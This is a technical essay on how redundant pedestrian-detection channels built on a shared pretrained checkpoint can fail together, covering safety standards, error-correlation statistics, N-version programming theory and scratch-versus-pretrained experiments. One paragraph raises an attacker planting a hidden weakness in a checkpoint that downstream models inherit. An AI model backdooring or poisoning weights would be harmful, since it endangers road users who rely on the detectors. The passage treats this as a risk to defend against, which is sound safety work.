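# Reducing correlated errors between redundant perception channels built on pretrained models

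## Redundant channels and the pretrained weights they share

Redundant perception means giving a machine two or more separate ways of sensing and interpreting the same scene, so that one can catch what another misses. Automated cars use it to find pedestrians, other vehicles and road signs. Engineers call each complete path from input to output a channel if it can do the safety task on its own.

Suppose a carmaker orders pedestrian detectors from two teams, and both teams start from the same pretrained network. The teams work in different cities, write their own code, film their own streets, hire their own labelers, and don't see each other's work. The detectors have separate documentation, but a large part of each detector's knowledge of what people look like comes from that shared network.

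The downloaded part is the backbone, the large part of a network that turns raw pixels into features, which are lists of numbers that summarise shapes, textures and objects. Another organisation has already trained it, usually on far more images than a detector team could collect. That earlier training is called pretraining, and the saved set of weights is called a checkpoint. Each team then adds a small output layer and trains on its task data, the labelled examples of the job. In linear probing, the team freezes the backbone and trains only the new layer, so two teams that start from the same checkpoint run identical weights everywhere except the output layer. In full fine-tuning, the team trains every weight, so the two backbones become different, but nothing guarantees that they differ enough to make different mistakes.

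Checkpoints also differ in their pretraining objective, the task the backbone was first trained on. Supervised pretraining trains the network to predict human-assigned image labels. Self-supervised pretraining uses only images. The network might fill in a hidden patch or learn to produce similar features for two crops of the same photograph. Contrastive image-text pretraining trains the network to match each image to its own caption rather than to the captions of other images.

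Reusing pretrained weights is ordinary practice, and it appears in safety guidance too. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through the development of a stop-sign detector for a vehicle with several parallel information channels. The detector starts from the weights of an autonomous truck's perception system, because training a model is expensive and the truck encountered similar driving scenes. Hawkins justifies the choice by faster learning and the detector's own performance requirements, but does not consider whether another channel in the vehicle might be derived from the same weights.

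### Why engineers duplicate channels

Redundancy is appealing partly because it reduces the data needed to demonstrate safety. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind BMW's first system that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. In its example, a car has three sensors and brakes when at least two detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the sensors miss zero, one and two pedestrians respectively. If their failures are independent, the vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Testing the whole system as a black box would require about 100,000 successful stops to support the same estimate, or 100 times as much data.

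All of that saving depends on the channels failing independently. Werling and colleagues assume this in what they call a first analysis, because the sensors are of three different kinds: a camera, a lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) and a radar. If one shared weakness made two of the three miss the same pedestrian once in 10,000 encounters, it would by itself cause about nine times as many failures as the calculation predicts. A test of 1,000 encounters would have about a one-in-ten chance of revealing this weakness.

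A common cause is a single fault or weakness that makes several channels fail at the same time. A shared power supply is the textbook example. Reliability engineers call the share of a component's failures that arise this way the beta factor, and their usual remedy is diversity. Redundancy means having more than one of something. *Key Safety Design Overview in AI-driven Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) defines diversity as using alternative technologies or methods for the same task. For example, the chip and driver-assistance company Mobileye builds one channel on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar, and each produces its own model of the surroundings.

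Doran and Reif (2020), in *Examining Redundancy in the Context of Safe Machine Learning*, tested pairs of networks that read handwritten digits. They did not test two identical networks because they expected such a pair to reveal only random hardware errors. Two fully connected networks that differed only in numerical precision misread 1.60% and 1.51% of 10,000 test images, and they agreed on the same wrong digit in 1.12%. When a fully connected network was paired with a convolutional one, the two agreed on a wrong digit in only 0.19% of images. But the convolutional network misread only 0.42%, so its partner repeated nearly half of its mistakes. Independent errors would have coincided on fewer than one image, so using a different architecture did not make the errors independent. None of these networks started from a general-purpose pretrained backbone, so the overlap had other sources (all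 had learned from the same digits). Because the networks and images were tiny, these percentages are a weak guide to results on street scenes.

### Why a copy does not cure a blind spot

Safety engineers separate random hardware faults from systematic ones. A memory cell that flips is a random fault. It affects one chip at one moment, and a second chip running the same program will almost certainly be fine. A systematic fault comes from the specification, the design or the development process, so a second copy of the program has the same fault, which recurs whenever the conditions that expose it do.

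A learned blind spot behaves in the second way. Doran and Reif showed a trained network the same image 10,000 times and got the same output every time. Similarly, a detector that misses a certain pedestrian will miss that pedestrian again given the same pixels, and so will a copy of the detector. In *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, Burton (2022) describes how limitations in the training data or the model's architecture leave an insufficiency in the trained model. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose this insufficiency and cause an erroneous output. If later checks fail to catch the error, the system acts unsafely.

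Road-vehicle standards distinguish malfunctions from functional insufficiencies. ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard, covers malfunctions, which are departures from specified behaviour. ISO 21448, a companion standard, covers functional insufficiencies, such as when a network runs exactly as trained but still misses a pedestrian. The distinction determines which standard applies, but a duplicate of the network can still make the same error. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems*, Fu, Seemann and colleagues (2024) examined more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which automated test cars in California handed over or lost control to a human driver. They found that insufficiencies caused five times as many of these cases as system faults did.

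Part 9 of ISO 26262 sets requirements for finding common causes through the analysis of dependent failures, which are failures whose joint probability is not the product of their separate probabilities. Engineers list whatever could make two supposedly independent elements fail together, or let a failure in one spread to the other. They then remove or control each cause they judge plausible. The analysis matters most when a developer splits one strict safety requirement between two elements and lets each meet a lower integrity level, because this is allowed only if the elements are sufficiently independent.

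For the two pedestrian detectors, the list would begin with power, wiring, clocks, camera mounts and software libraries. The checkpoint belongs on it too, and the method allows for that, but an analyst can only include it if both teams have recorded where their weights came from. Werling and colleagues see a further difficulty in applying ISO 26262 to perception at all, because developers are expected to resolve every error they identify under the standard, and a perception system will always have some infrequent errors left.

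### What the AI safety standards require

ISO/IEC TR 5469 has the most explicit wording on diversity between learned components. The Bureau of Indian Standards adopted this technical report unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It recommends combining redundancy with diversity and lists eight forms: different teams, separate labelling rules, different problem formulations, different training data, diverse hardware, diverse sensing, diverse self-checks and diversity of the AI technology itself. The list does not include pretrained weights, so the two teams in the example could meet the items on teams, labelling rules and training data while building both products on the same checkpoint. A strict reader might take "different training data" to include pretraining data, but the clause leaves that open.

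The same clause suggests that developers who rely on redundancy use simulation to show that redundant networks have no common cause failures. This is hard to show because, although a simulator can expose a shared failure under conditions its builders thought to include, the blind spots that matter most may lie outside those conditions.

The automotive document is ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, published in December 2024. ISO explains in the introduction that the technology varies too much and changes too fast for detailed requirements, so each project must build its own safety argument. The document adapts TR 5469's redundancy patterns to road vehicles, but its architectural measures are in an informative annex, which is not binding. The 2024 draft of that annex has separate headings for "Measures for architectural redundancy" and "Transfer learning" (the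 reuse of learned weights), with transfer learning listed among the training measures. The binding text is general and, as Hawkins reproduces it, requires developers to argue that their chosen measures are effective. A developer can therefore include the independence of two checkpoints in that argument, and an assessor can ask the developer to do so.

Several relevant standards are being revised. ISO lists PAS 8800 as due for revision, and a proposed successor registered in March 2026, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, would contain general requirements and leave particular methods such as machine learning to later parts. ISO/IEC TS 22440, which has the same title as TR 5469, is to contain requirements where the earlier report offered guidance. Its first part covers architectures, according to the project entry for *Artificial intelligence* at DIN, the German standards institute. Comments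 on a committee draft of the third part, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026. The consultancy Omnex (2026) gives the second quarter of 2028 as the publication date for the third edition of ISO 26262. Teams choosing backbones today will mostly have to decide for themselves how to handle shared weights.

### How one checkpoint can weaken both channels

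Burton's causal chain applies to a pretrained checkpoint, except that the insufficiency can arise before either team begins work. It can reach both channels by four routes.

One way shared pretrained weights can cause correlated errors is through features the backbone never learned. Pretraining keeps features that help with its objective and may discard the rest. For example, encoding a small, dim figure at the edge of a photograph does little to help a network name the main object. If the backbone gives that figure and a patch of shadow almost the same features, no output layer can reliably tell them apart. Linear probing keeps the backbone frozen, so neither channel can recover the missing feature. Full fine-tuning can rebuild it, but only if the task data contain enough such figures.

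A backbone can also pass on misleading cues it learned in pretraining. People in photographs are mostly upright and often on pavements, so posture and background help predict whether a person is present, even though neither defines a person. A detector that relies on these cues may miss someone lying in the road. Fine-tuning may not correct this, because ordinary street images contain the same regularities and may reinforce the cues.

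Gaps in the pretraining data have a similar effect, even though the objective might well have rewarded the right feature if the data had included the relevant examples. The data may contain very few wheelchair users, or little heavy snow or clothing from another region. Both detectors are then subject to the same distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in use and those in training, unless a team happens to fill the gap with its own task data.

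An attacker could deliberately alter a checkpoint before engineers download it, planting a weakness that ordinary tests do not reveal and that some of the models built on the checkpoint inherit. Past failure rates are a poor guide to this risk because the attacker chooses when to exploit the weakness.

Evidence from language models suggests that taking the two checkpoints from different suppliers, an obvious precaution, does not fully prevent correlated errors. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier studies which found that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Vision backbones may behave differently, but having different suppliers is weak evidence that two checkpoints are independent.

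Engineers have four design choices that go further. Training one channel from scratch removes the shared file and, in principle, all four routes. Using backbones with different pretraining objectives should lead the channels to miss different features and pick up different cues, but it closes the routes through data gaps and tampering only if the checkpoints also differ in their data and origin. Fully fine-tuning a shared backbone, instead of freezing it, may restore missing features and weaken misleading cues. Feeding the channels different modalities (kinds of input), such as camera images and lidar points, should keep a scene that triggers a blind spot in one channel from triggering it in the other. If the second sensor's data need a separate backbone, this choice can also cut the remaining routes.

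## Measuring how often two channels fail together

Comparing the four choices requires measuring how often both channels are wrong on the same input. This joint failure rate depends on each channel's error rate and on how strongly the errors are correlated.

### From two error rates to a joint failure rate

Score each channel on every test input, writing 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Call channel A's score X and channel B's score Y. The average of X is A's error rate, pA, and the average of Y is B's error rate, pB. The product XY equals 1 only when both channels are wrong, so its average is the joint failure rate. By the definition of covariance, the average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance:

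P(both wrong) = pA·pB + Cov(X, Y)

The error correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A score that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)), which gives

P(both wrong) = pA·pB + ρ·√(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB))

The first term is the rate at which independent channels would fail together, and the second is the addition due to correlation. The formula is exact, whatever causes the errors to coincide. For scores that are either 0 or 1, zero correlation also implies independence, which is not true of measurements in general.

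The table applies the formula to two channels that are each wrong on 1% of inputs.

| ρ | Both wrong | B wrong, given that A is wrong | Exactly one wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 1% | 1.98% |
| 0.01 | 0.02% | 2% | 1.96% |
| 0.1 | 0.11% | 11% | 1.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.31% | 31% | 1.39% |
| 0.6 | 0.60% | 60% | 0.79% |
| 1 | 1% | 100% | 0% |

Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be negligible in most fields, doubles the joint failure rate here compared with independent channels. At 0.3, the channels fail together 31 times as often as independent ones would. At 0.6, adding the second channel removes only 40% of the first one's errors.

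Correlation matters more as channels improve. If both teams cut their error rate from 1% to 0.1%, the joint failure rate falls a hundredfold for independent channels but only about tenfold, from 0.31% to 0.03%, when ρ is 0.3. This is because the correlation term shrinks in proportion to p rather than p². In *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) approximate the joint failure rate as ρp + p² for small error rates. They conclude that redundancy delivers its full benefit only if ρ is about as small as p, but the correlations they measured between small image classifiers were mostly above 0.5.

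### How ρ compares with a beta factor

When the two error rates are equal, dividing the joint failure rate by p gives the chance that B is wrong when A is wrong:

P(B wrong | A wrong) = p + ρ(1−p)

For small p this is close to ρ, so a hardware engineer can read ρ roughly as a beta factor, the share of failures with a common cause. Lagos and Ávila (2026), in *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure*, say the beta factor is still the default model of common-cause failure in standards such as IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard. They put typical values at about 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment, and higher where components share their environment, design or maintenance. Their own simulations use 20% for poorly separated components and 50% for a stressed case. By this measure, two networks with a ρ of 0.6 are less well separated than the components in the stressed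 case.

The analogy with the beta factor helps in judging the size of ρ, but it is inexact in several ways. A beta factor divides up a failure rate over time, and a failed pump stays failed until someone repairs it. A detector may miss a pedestrian in one video frame and find them in the next. Two detectors that miss different frames have a low ρ per frame, yet both may find the pedestrian too late to brake. A value of ρ therefore needs a stated unit, such as a frame or a whole encounter.

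The beta-factor model also separates failures by cause, splitting the failure rate into faults that affect one component and events that affect the whole group. ρ measures coincident failures without separating them by cause, and it can fall slightly below zero, which a beta factor cannot.

The main practical difference between ρ and the beta factor is that ρ depends on both the pair of channels and the inputs used to measure it. Engineers can use a generic beta factor for a well-understood type of equipment, but a value of ρ measured on one test set can't be assumed to hold for another. The same two detectors may have nearly independent errors on clear days and almost identical ones in snow.

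### Other measures of shared error

Researchers who compare image models often report measures other than ρ. Readers can convert each of these into a joint failure rate only if the paper also gives both models' accuracies.

Error consistency comes from Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, who wanted to know whether networks and people find the same images difficult. They begin with the share of images on which two observers agree in the sense of both being right or both being wrong. Accurate observers agree often whatever their strategies. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, give the example of two that are each 95% accurate, which agree on at least 90% of images even if they never make an error on the same one. Error consistency corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from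 independent observers and dividing by the largest excess possible:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

This is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists and medical researchers use to compare human raters. If J stands for the joint failure rate, the observed agreement is 1 − pA − pB + 2J, and the expected agreement has pA·pB in place of J. Substituting both gives

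κ = 2(J − pA·pB) / (pA + pB − 2pA·pB)

When both channels have the same error rate p, κ reduces to (J − p²)/(p(1−p)), which equals ρ. If their error rates differ, κ is closer to zero than ρ.

In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) modelled one classifier as copying the other's response with a fixed probability and otherwise responding independently with the same accuracy. They proved that κ then equals the probability of copying. For example, a κ of 0.3 would result if the second channel repeated the first on 30% of inputs, whether the first was right or wrong.

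Error inconsistency is the share of inputs on which exactly one of two models is right, or pA + pB − 2J. Gontijo-Lopes, Dauphin and Cubuk use it in *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) because these are the inputs on which a combined system could still choose the correct answer. For two models with the same error rate p and an inconsistency of D, the error correlation is ρ = 1 − D/(2p(1−p)). For example, if two models each err on 24% of images and exactly one is right on 20%, ρ is about 0.45.

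The homogenisation ratio divides the joint failure rate by the rate expected under independence, J/(pA·pB). A ratio of 1 matches independence, and a larger ratio means that the channels fail on the same cases more often than independence predicts. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) introduced the ratio to study people who receive a bad outcome from every system they encounter, such as a job applicant whom every employer's software rejects.

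### How accuracy limits each measure

All of these measures depend on the models' accuracy. Suppose channel A is wrong on 1% of inputs and channel B on 4%. At one extreme, their errors are independent. At the other, B repeats every error A makes, so B cannot catch any of A's errors.

| Measure | Formula | Independent errors | B repeats all of A's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure rate (J) | P(both wrong) | 0.04% | 1% |
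| B wrong, given that A is wrong | J / pA | 4% | 100% |
| Error correlation (ρ) | (J − pA·pB) / √(pA(1−pA)·pB(1−pB)) | 0 | 0.49 |
| Error consistency (κ) | 2(J − pA·pB) / (pA + pB − 2pA·pB) | 0 | 0.39 |
| Error inconsistency | pA + pB − 2J | 4.92% | 3% |
| Homogenisation ratio | J / (pA·pB) | 1 | 25 |

In the bad case ρ is only 0.49 and κ only 0.39, though the errors overlap as much as the two error rates allow. Both coefficients can reach 1 only when the error rates are equal. A reader who saw "κ = 0.39" without the accuracies might conclude that the channels were fairly diverse.

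Error inconsistency is misleading in a different way, because a weak model differs from a strong one simply by being wrong more often. The useless pair scores 3%, while two fully independent channels with 1% error each score only 1.98%. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues avoided this problem in most of their comparisons by using only models with 74% to 78% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories. Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) did not restrict accuracy this way in *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*. They built all 364 three-member combinations of 14 ImageNet classifiers and found that combinations with more disagreement tended to improve less over their best member. Weak members probably explain part of that result.

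Error inconsistency also becomes insensitive to joint failures when the channels are very accurate. In the earlier table, it falls only from 1.98% to 1.96% as the joint failure rate doubles.

The homogenisation ratio can be at most 1 divided by the larger error rate. A ratio of 10 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.09 when both models err on 1% of inputs, but it means they share every error when both err on 10%. Bommasani and colleagues designed the ratio to be largely unrelated to accuracy and checked this in their experiments, but they acknowledge that it isn't guaranteed.

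Too few errors also make ρ and κ unreliable. If one channel makes no errors on the test set, ρ is undefined, and κ is exactly zero as long as the other channel makes at least one error. A test set that is too small or too easy can therefore produce what looks like evidence of independence. Klein and colleagues found by simulation that the 95% confidence interval for κ is about 0.2 wide even with 400 images, and that the estimate tends to be too low when accuracy is very high and images are few. This bias is dangerous in a safety argument because it makes the channels look more independent than they are.

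Statistics with the same name can also be calculated differently. Li, Sarna and Lin (2025), in *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models*, report "error correlations" between classifiers, but they calculate them with φK, a coefficient for categorical data, so their values cannot be used in the formula for ρ.

### Wrong together and wrong in the same way

Some redundant systems use a comparator, which checks whether two outputs match and triggers a fallback if they do not. If one channel reads a speed sign as 50 and the other reads it as 80, the comparator detects the conflict even if both are wrong. It fails only when both channels give the same wrong answer. The measures above do not distinguish matching wrong answers from differing ones, because they record only whether each answer was right.

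The difference depends on how many wrong answers are possible. If two digit readers chose at random among the nine wrong digits, they would match in one in nine joint failures on average. Real errors match more often because a badly written 4 tends to look like a 9 and rarely like a 0. Doran and Reif counted only images that both digit-reading networks misread as the same digit, so their figures set a lower limit on ρ. That limit is about 0.72 for their two similar networks and about 0.23 for the pair with different architectures.

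When both channels miss an object, they make the same error. If the object is a pedestrian, for example, both report an empty road, so the comparator has no disagreement to detect.

False alarms need a separate calculation from misses. Suppose the car brakes whenever either channel reports a pedestrian. Gottschalk and colleagues note that under such a rule, adding channels should reduce misses and increase false alarms. Correlated misses therefore make this system less safe, while correlated false alarms reduce unnecessary braking. A single ρ over all errors mixes the two effects. In a system with a comparator, independence also has a drawback, because two independent channels with 1% error rates disagree on nearly 2% of inputs, and each disagreement triggers the fallback.

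Errors in the test labels distort all of these figures. If an annotator marks an empty road as containing a pedestrian and both channels correctly report nothing, the test counts a joint failure. If two independent channels each have a true error rate of 1% and 0.2% of the test labels are wrong at random, the measured joint failure rate rises from 0.01% to about 0.21%, and the measured ρ from 0 to about 0.16.

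Wrong labels can also hide joint failures. An annotator may overlook the same dim figure that both detectors miss, and the test then records two correct answers. Someone has to inspect the apparent joint failures by hand, which is feasible because there are few. Finding hidden joint failures requires better ground truth, for instance from a second annotator or another sensor.

### Why separately built versions still fail together

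Software engineers faced the same problem with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a vote among the versions is meant to mask individual mistakes. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson published a test of whether such versions fail independently. They had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The programmers did not communicate, and every version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran the versions on a million random inputs and found significantly more simultaneous failures than would be expected if the versions failed independently. Their group later traced most of these failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometric calculations.

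In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents as the programmers. They varied the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed the acceptance tests. On 429 of a million inputs, at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

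Twenty-seven of the programs never failed, so correlation is defined only for the 210 pairs drawn from the other 21. The correlation was exactly 1 for 121 of these pairs, meaning that the two programs failed on the same inputs. The main cause was one geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, although a smaller circle sometimes contains them. Changing the language or the agent did not prevent this mistake.

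Majority voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But more than half of the single-program failures came from one very poor program, which any two better ones could outvote. Voting did not remove the shared mistake, and the worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already supplied a theory that accounts for such results. They treat each version as a random draw from all the programs that a development process might produce. For every input x, the difficulty function θ(x) is the probability that a randomly drawn version fails on x. Two versions drawn separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

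P(both wrong) = average of θ(x)² = p² + Var(θ)

where p is the average of θ(x). The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In all other cases versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never exchange a word.

Suppose, for example, that 90% of inputs are easy, with an error probability of 0.1%, and 10% are hard, with an error probability of 9.1%. The average error rate is 1%. Two versions that fail independently within each group are both wrong on 0.083% of inputs, about eight times the 0.01% expected if they failed independently at the average rate on all inputs. The corresponding ρ is about 0.07.

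Sharing a checkpoint adds a further term to this theory. Let θc(x) be the difficulty of an input for channels built on checkpoint c. If both teams use the same randomly chosen checkpoint, the joint failure rate becomes

P(both wrong) = p² + Var(θ) + average over x of Varc(θc(x))

The last term measures how much the difficulty of an input varies from one checkpoint to another. Suppose channels built on half of all checkpoints always miss a certain kind of pedestrian, and channels built on the other half always detect it. Two channels with separately drawn checkpoints then both miss this pedestrian a quarter of the time, while two channels that share a checkpoint both miss it half the time. Drawing the checkpoints separately removes the last term but leaves Var(θ), because some pedestrians are hard to detect with any checkpoint.

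Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to versions built by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the formula becomes

P(both wrong) = pA·pB + Cov(θA, θB)

A deliberate choice of methods can in principle make joint failures rarer than they would be for independent channels, because a covariance, unlike a variance, can be negative. Separate development by the same method can never do this on average. If the example is changed so that a different 10% of inputs is hard for each channel, say night scenes for A and low sun for B, each channel still errs on 1% of inputs, but the joint failure rate drops to about 0.002%, a fifth of the rate for independent channels. The correlation is then about −0.008, close to the lowest value possible at this error rate, −0.01.

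According to Rosales and colleagues, Littlewood and Miller expect fewer common failures when the design decisions are logically unrelated, their failures have different causes, and neither method is better than the other. But Rosales and colleagues overstate the result when they write that different difficulty functions lead to negatively correlated failures. Under the theory, negative correlation is possible but not guaranteed. If two methods differ in many ways but both do worst in fog, the covariance is positive.

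They also point out a problem with applying the theory to neural networks. A programmer chooses an algorithm, whereas a network's way of recognising a pedestrian emerges from its architecture, data and training. An engineer can choose a different pretraining objective or sensor, but only a test will show whether that changed the difficulty function as intended.

### How much data it takes to show that ρ is low

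Gottschalk and colleagues estimated how much redundancy could reduce the testing needed to prove that an automated car's perception is safe enough for better-than-human driving in Germany. Under their most favourable assumptions, proving this directly would take 1.5 trillion labelled video frames. Two independent channels would reduce that to about 52 million, because each would need testing only to the square root of the tolerable failure rate. With a correlation of 0.01 between the channels, the number rises to about 37 billion.

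The developer must therefore show that ρ is about as small as the channels' error rate, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculated the cost of doing so. Let p_tol be the highest tolerable joint failure rate, so that each channel may fail at a rate of √p_tol. The standard error of a measured correlation near zero is about 1/√N for N test inputs. To show with a chosen level of confidence that ρ is no larger than √p_tol, the developer needs z/√N ≤ √p_tol, where z is the matching value from the normal distribution. Solving for N gives

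N ≈ z² / p_tol

Directly testing the whole system takes about 3/p_tol inputs with no joint failures to show with 95% confidence that the joint failure rate is below the tolerable rate p_tol. Proving low correlation therefore takes about as many inputs as the direct test it was supposed to replace.

The paper's formula uses the two-sided value of z, but the figure it gives for 95% confidence, 2.706, is the square of the one-sided value. The two-sided figure is 3.84. A safety argument needs only an upper limit on ρ, so the one-sided figure is the more natural choice. The conclusion holds with either figure.

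If two channels fail independently, each can err on 1% of inputs and still meet a tolerable joint failure rate of 1 in 10,000. If independence were certain, about 370 error-free inputs per channel would be enough to show that each meets its 1% limit. Otherwise, showing that ρ is below 0.01 requires about 27,000 inputs (one-sided) or 38,000 (two-sided). The direct test requires 30,000. Both channels must also have processed the same labelled scenes, so two separate test campaigns cannot supply these inputs.

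Independent channels with 1% error would fail together only about three times in 27,000 inputs, too few for the normal approximation to be reliable. A ρ of 0.01, the largest value that passes the test, also already implies twice the tolerable joint failure rate. A developer with that much paired data would do better to count the joint failures directly than to rely on ρ.

Butler and Finelli of NASA came to a similar conclusion about conventional software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the reliability that life-critical systems need. They also considered the subjective arguments for independence too weak for engineers to adopt it as an axiom.

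Much smaller tests can show that a correlation is high. On 10,000 labelled images, two channels with 1% error make about 100 errors each. They should have about one error in common if they are independent, 31 if ρ is 0.3 and 60 if ρ is 0.6. A test of this size can rank backbones or sensors whose correlations differ that widely. It cannot separate a ρ of 0 from a ρ of 0.01, because the expected counts are one and two.

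## Training one channel from scratch

A network trained from scratch starts with random weights and learns to detect pedestrians only from the task data. If one of the two detector teams trains its network this way while the other keeps the downloaded checkpoint, the two detectors no longer share any pretrained weights.

### What random weights remove and what they leave

Training one channel from random initialisation eliminates all four ways a checkpoint can weaken both channels, because that channel inherits neither the checkpoint's weights nor the influence of its pretraining data. In Eckhardt and Lee's theory, the joint failure rate then no longer includes the extra term for a shared checkpoint.

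The two channels' difficulty functions still covary. Both teams may still train on the same street scenes, follow the same labelling rules and pick the same published architecture. The scratch channel also loses the benefit of pretraining, which exposes a network to far more varied images than most task datasets contain. A gap in the task data that the checkpoint would have filled may become a new blind spot.

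Training one channel from scratch may lower the error correlation, ρ, but raise that channel's own error rate. When error rates are small and ρ is not, the joint failure rate (how often both channels are wrong) is roughly ρ·√(pA·pB), where pA and pB are the channels' error rates. Suppose two pretrained channels each err on 1% of inputs with a ρ of 0.6, so that both are wrong on 0.60%. If replacing one with a scratch channel lowers ρ to 0.4, the joint failure rate still rises when the scratch channel errs on more than about 2.2% of inputs. To avoid such a rise, the scratch channel's error rate can be at most (old ρ / new ρ)² times that of the channel it replaces, and this limit is lower when error rates are high.

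### An experiment on faces

Bommasani and colleagues expected systems that share more components to fail the same people more often. They tested this on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labeled for visible attributes. One model predicted whether a person was wearing earrings, and another predicted whether the person was wearing a necklace. A joint failure meant that both models were wrong about the same person.

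The researchers built each model in three ways, always with the same vision transformer architecture. Two versions started from CLIP, a network OpenAI trained to match images to captions. One used linear probing and the other used full fine-tuning. The third started from random weights and learned only from CelebA. Every model trained for ten passes through the data, and the researchers repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

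Probing was predicted to produce the most shared failures, followed by fine-tuning and then training from scratch. Instead, models trained from scratch had the highest homogenisation ratio (joint failures relative to the number expected if the models failed independently), followed by probed models and then fine-tuned ones.

They conjecture that narrow task data can be a stronger common cause of errors than a broad pretrained checkpoint. The scratch models were trained only on CelebA, so both could absorb its quirks. CLIP had already been trained on a much larger and more varied collection, which may have kept the models built on it from picking up the same quirks.

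A parallel experiment on text used RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and four classification tasks that included film reviews and hate speech. The tasks had no individuals in common, so the researchers compared failure rates between texts that mentioned men, women or neither. Probing again produced more homogeneous failures than fine-tuning. BitFit, which leaves 99.92% of the pretrained weights unchanged, did about as well as full fine-tuning. The experiment didn't include a model trained from scratch, so it can't confirm the surprising result on faces.

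The face experiment also differs from a redundant detector. Its two models did different jobs, whereas redundant channels do the same one. Long hair that covers both the ears and neck could make a person hard for both models. Both scratch models also used the same architecture and training photographs. The experiment shows what happens when both channels start from random weights, but an engineer would more likely pair a scratch channel with a pretrained one.

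Ten passes is also a short training run for a vision transformer with random weights. An undertrained model may rely on a crude cue, such as men seldom wearing jewellery, and then misclassify the same men on both tasks. Bommasani and colleagues also dropped two easier attributes, eyeglasses and neckties, because no one was misclassified on all four tasks. Their findings come from tasks where errors were common, whereas a safety channel should make few errors.

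Their experiments on tables of credit, census and law-school records give the conjecture some support. They used simple models without any pretraining. Models that learned from the same records generally failed the same people more often than models that learned from separate samples of equal size, even though the error rates were nearly identical. The difference tended to shrink as the samples grew.

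Li and colleagues trained small models on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, and compared their errors on 500 others. Two convolutional networks had strongly correlated errors, but their errors correlated only weakly with those of decision-tree models, logistic regression and fully connected networks. This suggests that, for a channel trained from scratch, using a different kind of model reduces correlated errors more than using new random weights. However, Li and colleagues did not tune the models for accuracy, and differences in accuracy may explain part of the result.

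Language models are a much larger-scale parallel, because competing developers train their own weights. According to *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), when two models both erred on one leaderboard's questions, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more correlated errors, even when their developers and architectures differed. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. These correlations are based on the size and direction of forecasting errors, so they are not values of ρ. The paper's first suggested explanation is overlapping training data, which separate initial weights do not remove.

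### Pairing a scratch network with a pretrained one

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) includes the mixed pair that an engineer would build, with one pretrained network and one trained from scratch. The study trained copies of ResNet-50 on the same task, some starting from weights pretrained on ImageNet and others from random weights, and counted the test images that each pair of networks both got wrong.

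One task was to sort clip art into 345 categories. The fine-tuned network reached 74.3% accuracy, and the network trained from scratch reached 57.9%. The table gives the published counts, with values of ρ calculated for a test set of about 14,600 images.

| Pair | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Share of first network's errors that the second gets right | Approximate ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two fine-tuned | 3,165 | 1,203 | 16% | 0.78 |
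| One fine-tuned, one from scratch | 3,263 | 3,461 | 14% | 0.52 |
| Two from scratch | 5,359 | 1,631 | 13% | 0.77 |

Replacing one fine-tuned network with one trained from scratch cut the correlation by a third, but the number of joint failures rose slightly. The scratch network caught fewer of its partner's mistakes than a second fine-tuned copy did, because it was much less accurate. The mixed pair also disagreed almost three times as often, so a comparator would have triggered the fallback far more often. Both kinds of network trained for 100 passes, and longer training might have helped the scratch network.

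Neyshabur and colleagues found that the images only the fine-tuned network got wrong were mostly ambiguous, while those only the scratch network got wrong included many easy ones. Much of the drop in correlation therefore came from new mistakes by the scratch network, which do not improve safety.

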